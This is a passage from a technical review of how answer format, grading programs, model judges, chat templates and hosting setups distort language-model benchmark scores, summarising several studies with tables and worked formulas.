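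For this reason, it helps to report several figures. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025) reports the share of replies that start with the right answer, the share that don't start with any valid answer, and the share that a model judge accepts as equivalent to the right answer. If many replies don't start with a valid answer, the share that start with the right one may be a poor measure of the model's knowledge.

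### Replies that a program reads wrongly

The multiplication above assumes that the program grades every readable reply correctly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe a case in which this assumption failed badly. Their prompt asked for a final line stating the chosen letter, but their scorer searched the whole reply and took the last option mentioned. Suppose a model answers the planet question like this:

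```
The answer is C. Venus (A) is the second planet,
Earth (B) is the third and Mars (D) is the fourth.
```

The scorer would record D. This error penalised models that explained their answers but not models that answered briefly. On one test, it gave the newly trained model a false gain of 29.8 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers changed the scorer to look for the requested line first.

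They later found a smaller error in the same scorer. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, so the scorer read 114.200 as 114.2 instead of 114,200. It could also read 3,5 as 35. The error affected only 5 of 1,100 mathematics answers, but it would never show up in a test on English replies. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a widely available extractor for a multilingual mathematics benchmark makes a similar assumption about number formatting, which can lower scores in French and German.

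In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error across 36 open models and 15 tasks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and compared pattern-based grading with the verdicts of a large model, which agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. On open-ended mathematics, pattern-based grading lowered Llama-3-70B's measured accuracy by 30.4 points, 29 of which came from unreadable replies. On multiple-choice tasks, it lowered Qwen-3-32B's by 23.8 points, which dropped the model about 18 places in the ranking. Almost all of that loss came from replies that the grading program read but failed to match with the right answer, so a high readability rate is not enough to show that a grader works.

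### The Format Sensitivity Index

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured accuracy and readability separately while changing the wrapper, meaning the instructions and layout around a question. Under the five wrappers, models had to give a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between explicit markers, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Each of four models answered 200 questions from each of seven tasks, five times per wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies.

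The index is the range in accuracy across the five wrappers. Mehta calculates the same range for readability. The table gives the averages over the seven tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Range of accuracy | Range of readability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The JSON wrapper asked Phi-4 for a JSON object and no Markdown, but 85.3% of its replies began with a Markdown code-block marker. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and the measured accuracy was 0.7%. Breaking the instruction would matter to a developer whose software needs plain JSON, but the score understates how well Phi-4 could answer the questions. Its accuracy averaged at least 76% with the best wrapper for each task.

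The same figures show why a tester can't always calculate a model's true accuracy from a low score. Dividing 0.7 by 2.8 gives an accuracy of only 25% among the readable replies, but those few replies were evidently not a fair sample of what Phi-4 could do.

Mehta also ran a regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and wrappers. A 10-point rise in the percentage of readable replies was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. The scoring rule guarantees some relationship of this kind, which weakens the evidence. If a model is right in 80% of its readable replies, making another 10% of all its replies readable adds 8 points. The limit of 24 tokens per reply may also have exaggerated the effect, since a model that reasoned at length could run out of space before giving its answer. The study is good evidence that unreadable replies can account for a very large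 spread, but four models are too few to establish how common this is.

### "Flaw or Artifact?"

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether prompt sensitivity comes mostly from grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

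The researchers then compared the usual grading method for each benchmark with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the right answer and the tested model's reply, and checked whether the two answers matched. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual method was log-likelihood scoring, which the researchers could apply only to the four open models. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it was word overlap with the reference answer. For MATH, a program extracted the answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the right one. They graded SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, only with the model judge.

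The largest change was on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its average was about 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judge's scores, which is too wide for so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint.)

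Rankings also became more stable. The next table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both templates. Each row uses the same models for both methods, except that the judge's figure for NarrativeQA may cover a different set.

| Benchmark | Usual grading | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
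| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Results on MATH barely changed, which suggests that a carefully written grading program can be as stable as a model judge. The researchers also tested two older models. For one of them, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the judge cut the standard deviation from 14 points to 2, so the improvement isn't due only to newer models. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the grading rather than the models.

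The evidence for this is strong on ARC-Challenge, but it covers a limited range of formats. The multiple-choice templates changed the wording of the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the reply. The SimpleQA templates changed only an opening sentence. No template used the unusual separators and spacing of FormatSpread. Better grading might well have reduced the spreads in the FormatSpread study too, but Hua and colleagues did not test this.

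Their multiple-choice comparison also changed both whether the model could write a reply and how its answer was graded. Log-likelihood scoring does not let the model write, whereas the judge graded a full reply. Five of the 12 templates asked for a set phrase such as "I have chosen option". A letter would naturally follow that phrase, but the program may have looked for the answer before the model could write the phrase. The improvement could come from letting the model reply, from more flexible grading, or from both. Grading the same written replies with a strict program would have helped to separate these effects.

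### Can a model judge hide real differences?

A judge that accepts wrong answers can make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose that a judge accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy is

$$s\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

The measured difference between two formats is then the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. This multiplier is 1 for a perfect judge and smaller for a lenient one, so a lenient judge shrinks every measured difference.

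*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge with this fault. On a sample of multiple-choice replies in six languages, the judge marked 66.0% as correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. It accepted about 47% of the replies that the reviewers had rejected, and the published figures imply that it accepted about 97% of those they had accepted. The multiplier is therefore about 0.5, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 5.

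The judge's errors also seem to have varied with the language. Using its verdicts would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8, a larger reduction than the overall multiplier predicts. A simple program that compared the chosen letter with the right one agreed with the reviewers' reading of that letter 98.1% of the time. On free-text questions the same judge was too strict, and its pass rates were 6 to 8 points below the human ones. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges also often disregard the supplied answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

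Hua and colleagues checked their judge model more carefully than most. Three people graded 600 replies per benchmark, and on ARC-Challenge their majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with that of the judge, Gemini. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead gave nearly the same averages. Judge leniency is therefore unlikely to explain the ARC-Challenge result, although the human check covered only one model per benchmark.

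### Effects that survive better grading

The human grades also show that individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Across the six benchmarks, the model got 27% of questions right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The average hardly moved because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

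Asking for structured output can lower the average score too. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the models scored an average of 10.1 points lower than with ordinary replies when graded by the original extraction program. Many of the answers marked wrong were right but in an unfamiliar form, such as "10%" where the reference answer was "10". When a model judged the answers instead, the loss was 6.6 points. Grading errors explain about a third of the original loss, and the rest appears to be real.

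A second comparison in the same study supports the same conclusion. Some systems can force a model to produce valid JSON or XML by blocking any token that would break the format. Across the six open models, this raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%. Lee and colleagues scored accuracy even when the format was invalid, and it fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary replies. Forcing a valid format therefore did not recover the lost accuracy, but letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer did help.

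Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did as well or slightly better on average when the prompt asked for structured output. But when the researchers forced GPT-5.4-nano to produce valid XML, its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points because it often filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of working out the problem. The older GPT-5-nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suggest that the developers may have trained GPT-5.4-nano's structured output mainly on JSON.

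The requested format can also keep a model from reasoning before it answers. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 10% on hard mathematics problems when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because in practice it wrote the call without first working through the problem. Better answer extraction can't fix this, since the model never worked out the answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the effect of the format depends on the task. Asking for only a letter turned their models' apparent 3-point deficit on common-sense questions into a 1.7-point gain, but it pushed the original model below chance on logic problems.

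Small changes to the input still affect some strong models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) took the worst result from each group of changes and averaged the drops over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Typos and other changes to words lowered scores by up to 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 9.3 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These changes go beyond formatting because they damage the text of the question. Padding the prompt with extra spaces, quotation marks and line breaks lowered the same models' scores by 1.9 and 0.8 points, compared with 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the worst result exaggerates each drop somewhat, and chance could account for much of the padding's small effect on the two frontier models.

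## What happens when the chat template or special tokens differ from those used in training?

Unlike a separator or an option label, a chat template has a single correct form, which is the layout of the conversations the developer used in post-training. A tester can get it wrong by leaving the template out, using another model's template or misplacing a single token. Some of these errors lower scores by tens of points. In other tests, though, models did better without their own template, so the layout used in training isn't always the best one for measuring what a model can do.

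### No template

If a tester sends the planet question to an instruction-tuned model without its chat template, the model receives only the question and options as plain text, with no marker to show that the user's message has ended and a reply should begin. The model may still answer, or it may extend the question, as a base model might.

Hugging Face's *Evaluations with Chat Formats* (2024) compared seven open chat models with and without their templates on IFEval, a set of 541 requests that a program can check, such as writing 450 to 500 words. The template raised every model's score. The largest gain was 39 points, for Zephyr-7B-beta, with margins of error of about 3 to 4 points. For some models, the template also added the system message "You are a helpful assistant", but such a general message probably explains little of a gain that large. According to the article, the effect may not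 carry over to other kinds of test.

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent effect. They gave two chat models a passage containing the answer to a question. They told the models to extract the answer in at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained it, and cut off every reply after 15 tokens. They then added the chat template, raised the cutoff to 100 tokens, and finally removed the five-token rule and the "NO-RES" option. The table shows accuracy in percent after each step.

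| Model | No template, 15 tokens | Template, 15 tokens | Template, 100 tokens | Template, 100 tokens, revised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 60.9 | 9.1 | 54.7 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.6 | 67.5 | 77.7 | 87.0 |

Without the chat template, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". The model had continued the prompt as if it were a worksheet with a blank to fill in. Using the template eliminated most of these placeholders.

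Llama 2 had the opposite problem. With the template, it replied more like an assistant, often starting with a phrase such as "Here is the answer", and the 15-token limit cut the reply off before the answer appeared. More than half of its wrong replies were cut off this way. Because the researchers made the changes in sequence, the results don't show how either model would have done without a template at 100 tokens.

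A missing template can also make an unrelated change look helpful. Without the template, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 68.7% when the researchers put 12 irrelevant documents before the useful one. Cuconasu and colleagues had reported gains from irrelevant documents in older models and concluded that such text can help. With the template, the longer limit and the revised instruction, irrelevant documents no longer helped Llama 3, which scored 87.0% with none and 85.1% with 14.

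### Another model's template

If a tester uses another model's markers, the tokenizer may have no reserved tokens for them. In that case, it splits each marker into ordinary pieces, such as brackets and letters, which the model receives as part of the text. The prompt also lacks the markers that showed the start of a reply in training. Hugging Face warns that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, but its guide gives no figures.

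Using a template other than the model's own does not always hurt performance, at least when the template consists of ordinary text. The Alpaca template, which dates from a 2023 collection of instructions and replies, has no special markers and uses plain headings to separate the instruction from the response. *CaLLM* (2026) compared it with Gemma 3's own chat format. On the eight tasks of the TRACE-8 benchmark, the average score was 0.31 with the Alpaca template and 0.21 with Gemma's. Alpaca did at least as well on every task, and its lead was largest on tasks that required structured output. On another benchmark, CITB-19, the averages were 0.34 and 0.35, but the two templates did well on different kinds of task.

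### Errors of a single token

Smaller mistakes are harder to notice because the prompt looks right on the screen. One is a duplicated beginning-of-text token. Many templates already include this token, so if a program converts the conversation to text and then runs the tokenizer with its usual settings, the tokenizer may add another. The model then receives two in a row, which would rarely, if ever, have appeared in its training data. Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance, but again gives no figures. It recommends converting the messages directly into tokens or setting the tokenizer not to add special tokens.

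The opposite mistake is to leave out the beginning-of-text token, so that the sequence starts with a role marker or an ordinary word. This is a mistake only if the developer trained the model with that token at the start. OpenAI's gpt-oss conversations, for example, start with the marker that opens a message.

If the prompt omits the header that opens the assistant's turn, the model has to generate it before replying, and may continue the user's message instead. That risk depends on the template. In Mistral-7B-Instruct's format, the reply directly follows the marker that closes the user's message, so there is no assistant header to omit.

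Testers can also switch off a model's reasoning by accident when they prefill its reply, which means writing the first words themselves. Some models reason in a separate block before the visible reply, and Hugging Face explains that prefilling the visible reply closes this block, so the model can't reason inside it. This happens even if the tester only wanted to control the answer's layout.

The last common error is a stray space between the prompt and the answer. The LM Evaluation Harness adds this space by default, which is natural after "Answer:" in plain text. In a chat layout, the reply starts immediately after the assistant's header, so the harness removes the space when it applies a template. Otherwise, log-likelihood scoring would measure the probability of "C" with a space in front, where replies in training usually started without one. *Mind the Gap* found that this kind of detail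 can change which model ranks first.

### The Qwen2.5-Math experiment

Base models may have seen no chat template during pretraining. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how templates affect such models by giving 500 mathematics questions to base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models tried to answer more often with a suitable template than without one. Even without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question.

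The researchers then measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five sets of problems. The models could write up to 3,000 tokens and always chose the most probable next token. There were four kinds of prompt:

- The question alone.
- The Qwen template, which adds Qwen's chat markers and a system message asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer.
- Four solved examples followed by the question, a traditional way to test a base model.
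- The R1 template, which DeepSeek used for its own model. It describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in plain text, and asks for tags around the reasoning and the answer.

The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on each set, in percent, and the average for both models.

| Prompt | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average, 7B | Average, 1.5B |
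|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen template | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 | 26.5 | 24.2 |
| Four examples | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 19.7 |
| R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

The paper gives a score of 0.2 for AIME 2024 with the question alone. This is probably a proportion that should have been written as a percentage, 20.0, since the average of 38.2 requires a score of about 20.

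For the 7B model, the question alone scored about 60% higher, in relative terms, than the traditional prompt with four examples. The R1 template reduced the same model's score to almost nothing. The model solved 69% of MATH-500 with one prompt and none of it with another, though its mathematical knowledge was clearly the same in both tests. An evaluator who tried only the R1 template could have concluded that the model was incapable of mathematics.

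The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the markers, because the Qwen and R1 templates also add instructions. But the Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning, which one would expect to help on these problems, and the model still did worse with it than with the question alone.

Liu and colleagues infer that Qwen's developers may have pretrained these models on questions and answers joined into continuous text. They knew that the pretraining data included question–answer pairs from a chat model, but the way the developers joined the pairs is a guess. If *q* is a question and *o* is its answer, training on the joined text raises

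$$\log p(q, o) = \log p(q) + \log p(o \mid q)$$

The second term is the log-probability of the answer immediately after the question. This training would teach the model to answer a question with no marker or introduction in between, which would explain why the Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer when given no template. It might also explain why four examples did not help, if the training text usually contained one question and one full solution at a time. The researchers had no direct evidence of the joined format, so this is an inference from the models' behaviour.

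### Were the test questions in the training data?

A rival explanation is that the models had memorised some of the test questions. A leaked question from a website would probably appear as plain text followed by its solution, so the question alone might be the best cue for recalling the solution.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether benchmark questions had leaked into training data by giving models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the questions exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 questions were in Qwen's training data.

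If memorisation were the only reason that removing the template helps, removing it should help only on memorised benchmarks. The next table combines completion rates from Wu and colleagues with scores from Liu and colleagues, all for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Benchmark | Questions completed exactly | Score, question alone | Score, Qwen template | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 69.0% | 50.6% | 18.4 |
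| AMC | 42.2% | 45.8% | 38.6% | 7.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 3.3 |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 21.3% | 9.9% | 11.4 |

On Minerva, the model could complete only one of the 272 questions exactly, yet its score more than doubled when the researchers removed the template. That gain of about 31 questions is unlikely to be chance, so leaked questions can't easily explain the whole effect. They may still have raised the MATH-500 scores and widened the gap there.

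The completion test is also limited, because a model could have learned the solution to a question without being able to reproduce the question word for word. The two explanations also overlap, because a leaked question followed by its solution is itself joined question–answer text.

Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template substantially lowered the MATH-500 scores of both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They attribute this to a mismatch between the template and pretraining. The harm from the template appears in two separate studies, but its cause is still uncertain.

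### When a model's own template lowers its score

Instruction-tuned models can score lower with their own chat template than with plain text, although the template might be expected to help them. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested six such models on 200 mathematics questions, once in plain text and once with each model's own template. All six scored lower with the template.

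The prompt asked for only a boxed final answer and included one solved example, "What is 1+1?". The software stopped each reply after 50 tokens. With the template, the example and the real question were in the same prompt text. The researchers also tested 10,000 questions with a prompt in which the template presented the example as an earlier exchange between the user and the assistant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

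| Model | Plain text, 200 questions | Template, 200 questions | Plain text, 10,000 questions | Template with earlier exchange, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

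On the 200-question test, the losses ranged from 0.5 to 39 points. Qwen3-8B's loss was one question and Qwen2.5-3B's was four, so chance could explain both. Presenting the example as an earlier exchange nearly removed Llama-3.2-3B's 18-point loss and turned Qwen3-32B's 39-point loss into a gain of almost 17 points. The wording and the grading program also differed in that test, but the results suggest that these two models' losses came more from the arrangement of the prompt than from the template itself.

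The 50-token reply limit probably explains much of the trouble. Even in plain text, 38.6% of Qwen3-32B's replies contained no boxed answer, because the model often started to reason and ran out of tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its plain-text accuracy on the second-hardest group of questions rose from 16.6% to 70.6%. A template that encourages a model to explain its work would make this problem worse. Mazuryk and colleagues saw the same interaction when Llama 2 began its replies with an introduction.

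Qwen2.5-3B's results on ASDiv, a set of 2,305 simple word problems, test this more directly. The prompt contained no solved example. With a 50-token limit, the model scored 0.4% in plain text and 40.1% with the template. With a 512-token limit, it scored 89.8% in plain text and 83.3% with the template. The short limit had therefore reversed the comparison, in this case in the template's favor. On MAWPS, a smaller set of word problems, plain text also led by about 6 points at 512 tokens.

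The reply limit can thus account for large differences in either direction, but not for every loss. The comparison at 512 tokens shows that a correct template can leave a model a few points below its best score. That comparison covers only one small model and two sets of easy problems, so it can't show how much of the six-model result would remain with longer replies.

### OpenAI's harmony format

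The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in August 2025, use an unusually detailed template called harmony. Each message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order. The system message specifies the reasoning level, the date and similar information, while the developer message contains instructions and tool descriptions. Tool results return to the model as separate messages.

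The assistant's output also has channels. Reasoning goes in the "analysis" channel and the answer for the user goes in "final". Most calls to the developer's own tools go in "commentary". For the planet question, the input ends with a marker that opens a message and the word "assistant". The model then generates:

1. A channel marker and the word "analysis", followed by its reasoning and an end-of-message marker.
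2. A new assistant header with the channel "final".
3. The answer, "Mercury", and a special marker that tells the software to stop.

When the software stores the model's answer to send back in the next turn, it must also replace the stop marker with the ordinary end-of-message marker. It should usually delete earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. But if the model has paused to call a tool, the software must keep the reasoning and return it with the tool's result.

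The gpt-oss models need the harmony format because OpenAI trained them on it, according to the company's guide to harmony. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* says a wrongly formatted prompt can cause a chain of errors in the output and will at least make tool calls less reliable. Neither guide reports how far scores fall. Tool calls are especially vulnerable because the model has to put the tool's name, the channel and the data where the software can read them. Reliable tool calls matter a great deal when gpt-oss works as a coding agent.

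OpenAI gives two reasons other than the template why companies that host the models may get poor results. Their software may fail to return the reasoning between tool calls. They may also need new code to run the weights, because OpenAI released them in a compact number format that was still relatively new.

### One model on different hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b on services run by different companies. It ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-question competition, 32 times on each service, requesting high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports the median scores and the explanations that had emerged by 20 August.

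| Host | First result | By 20 August | Explanation for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% | No gap |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | None given |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | None given |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | None given |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | Ignored reasoning setting |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed | Probably compression |
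| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% | None given |

One question is worth 3.3 points, so Parasail's median was one question below the best. The other gaps were larger. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running old software that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium for every request. Azure's score rose to the top level after Microsoft updated the software.

CompactifAI sells compressed versions of open models, which Willison considers a likely reason for its low score. Its result therefore probably doesn't measure the original weights. Willison doesn't attribute any of the gaps to a faulty template, although one could have caused the unexplained results.

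Azure's case shows that a template fault can be hard to distinguish from a settings fault. In the harmony format, the reasoning level is a line of text in the system message. If a host ignores the user's setting, the model can receive a prompt that has all the right markers but specifies the wrong reasoning level. A user who sees only the replies may be unable to tell which kind of fault occurred.

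AIME may also miss many template errors, because solving its problems doesn't require the developer's tools. A host could score well and still format tool calls incorrectly.

### How developers can check a host

OpenAI publishes a test for this purpose. A script sends a series of requests to the host, each of which should lead the model to call a tool. It checks whether the model called the right tool and whether the host returned the result in the expected structure. A host passes if it has no invalid requests and scores above 90% on two measures of reliability over *k* attempts. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the measures are

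$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

The measure on the left is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the one on the right is the chance that they all do. The second is much stricter. With five attempts, *p* would have to be about 0.98 for the chance that all succeed to exceed 90%.

OpenAI describes the script as a basic check that doesn't guarantee a correct implementation. It also publishes the programs it used to run three benchmarks, including AIME with 16 attempts per problem and GPQA with eight. A host or outside tester can run them and compare the results with OpenAI's. This comparison can reveal a serious fault, but a low score doesn't identify the cause.

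Willison points out that comparing replies with expected ones wouldn't work well, because models can give different outputs even with randomness turned down to zero. The template is easier to check, since converting messages into tokens involves no randomness. OpenAI publishes a library that does this conversion for gpt-oss, so a host can compare its tokens with the library's one by one. Outside testers normally can't do this, because hosted services don't usually show them the tokens sent to the model.

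## Why would a model do better on inputs that resemble its training data?

Because a language model predicts each token from everything before it, the format can change the prediction even when the question stays the same. In web text, some formats usually introduce correct solutions, while others are more common in unanswered exercises or discussions of mistakes. The main explanation of format sensitivity is that a model does best with formats that were followed by good answers in its training data.

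### The format as evidence

Suppose that the text after a question can be of several kinds, such as a worked solution, a wrong answer with a correction, or another question. If *q* is the question, *f* the format, *y* an answer and *k* a kind of text, then

$$P(y \mid q, f) = \sum_k P(k \mid q, f)\; P(y \mid q, f, k)$$

Here $P(k \mid q, f)$ is the probability that the text is of kind *k*, and $P(y \mid q, f, k)$ is the probability of the answer in text of that kind. Statisticians call a weighted sum like this a mixture. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds even if the model doesn't store a list of kinds.

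As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability 0.8 in a worked solution and 0.1 in any other text. One format makes a worked solution 90% likely and another makes it 40% likely. The expected accuracies are

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.38$$

The model is equally good at worked solutions in both cases. The whole 35-point gap comes from how likely it is to write one.

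These figures assume that software picks an answer at random according to the model's probabilities. Many tests take the most probable answer instead, which can make the effect more abrupt. Suppose that one wrong answer has a probability of 0.1 in worked solutions and 0.7 in other text:

| Probability of a worked solution | Right answer | Wrong answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.16 | Right |
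| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.46 | Wrong |

The choice switches when the probability of a worked solution falls below about 0.46. If many questions in a test are close to such a threshold, a small change of format can change the score a lot.

The formula also shows why "resembles the training data" is a loose description. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{solution} \mid f)}{P(\text{other} \mid f)} = \frac{P(f \mid \text{solution})}{P(f \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{solution})}{P(\text{other})}$$

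If worked solutions and other texts are equally common, a probability of 0.9 means the format occurs nine times as often in worked solutions as elsewhere, and 0.4 means it occurs two-thirds as often. The format's overall frequency cancels out, so a very common format that often appears in unanswered exercises could work worse than a rare one that almost always comes before a solution.

A strange format might also make the model less accurate when it writes worked solutions, for instance because it has had little practice matching options to unusual labels. The example excludes this effect by holding that accuracy at 0.8. In a real test, a model could score low because it produces the wrong kind of text, because it gives poorer answers within the right kind, or both.

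### Plausible text and correct answers

The mixture account raises a problem for testing base models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that developers train base models to produce plausible text, and that correct answers are only a by-product. This training therefore gives testers no reason to assume that every output is an attempt at the right answer.

Chan and colleagues' main example is a textbook that prints a question and an answer, then explains why the answer is wrong. A base model might likewise continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong. A grading program that reads only the first letter would record C as the model's answer. Better training data wouldn't remove the problem, because good textbooks include mistakes on purpose. Chan and colleagues found both a demonstration of a common supply-and-demand error and a mistaken solution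 to a Bayesian inference problem in the pretraining data for OLMo 2, an open model.

Even an instruction to answer correctly doesn't determine what kind of text the model will write. A base model could write "C" and then add a question about whether that answer is true or false, as if the whole prompt were the start of a longer exercise.

Instruction tuning reduces this ambiguity. In the training conversations, the text after the assistant's marker is always meant to be a successful reply. The marker is not expected to occur in the pretraining data, so it makes one kind of text in the mixture much more likely than all the others. Chan and colleagues conclude that testers have a stronger reason to treat an instruction-tuned model's errors as real failures of reasoning.

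They also tested whether base models distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. Each prompt began with a premise such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner." The valid version continued with "Ann had lunch", so Sam must have made dinner. The invalid version continued with "Sam made dinner", which leaves open whether Ann had lunch. Both versions ended with "Therefore,". The researchers made 7,600 prompts of each type by changing the names and activities, and gave them to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

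In both versions, a model could complete the pattern by picking the name that appeared only once and copying the words that followed it. This gives a valid conclusion in one version and a fallacy in the other. Most models completed most prompts in both versions this way. The smallest Gemma 3 model rarely wrote the expected fallacy, but the researchers found that the outlying models tended to make similar mistakes instead, such as mixing up the two activities.

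The results fit the claim that these models follow patterns of words regardless of validity. However, a model that reasons but makes a common human error would produce the same output. The experiment also included no instruction-tuned models, so it doesn't show how much instruction tuning would change the behaviour.

A low score from a base model may mean that it can't solve the problems or that it was continuing a different kind of text. A high score is stronger evidence of ability, unless the model could get the right answers from a simple pattern of words. Putting solved examples in the prompt makes the model more likely to give an answer, but Chan and colleagues warn that it may copy superficial features of the examples, such as how often each answer letter is correct.

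One objection is that many base models, such as Olmo 3, are also trained on questions with answers. Chan and colleagues reply that pretraining data can still include wrong answers, whereas developers select post-training data for success. This defends the general distinction, but the size of the problem must vary between models. Olmo 3's base model is probably much more likely than GPT-NeoX-20B to treat a lettered question as a request for the right letter.

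Another objection is that base models' scores often predict how well they will do after post-training. Chan and colleagues accept that the scores are useful for prediction, but worry that when a score rises after post-training, it's hard to tell how much of the increase comes from better reasoning and how much from a greater tendency to answer the question.

### Do more probable prompts work better?

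Testing whether familiar prompts work better requires a measure of familiarity. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) first tried counting how often prompts appeared in the training data of OPT, an open model family from Meta. Of 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news article, only nine appeared word for word, too few for a useful comparison.

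They turned to perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt of *n* tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Text that resembles the training data should usually have a lower perplexity, so the researchers predicted that prompts with lower perplexity would give better results.

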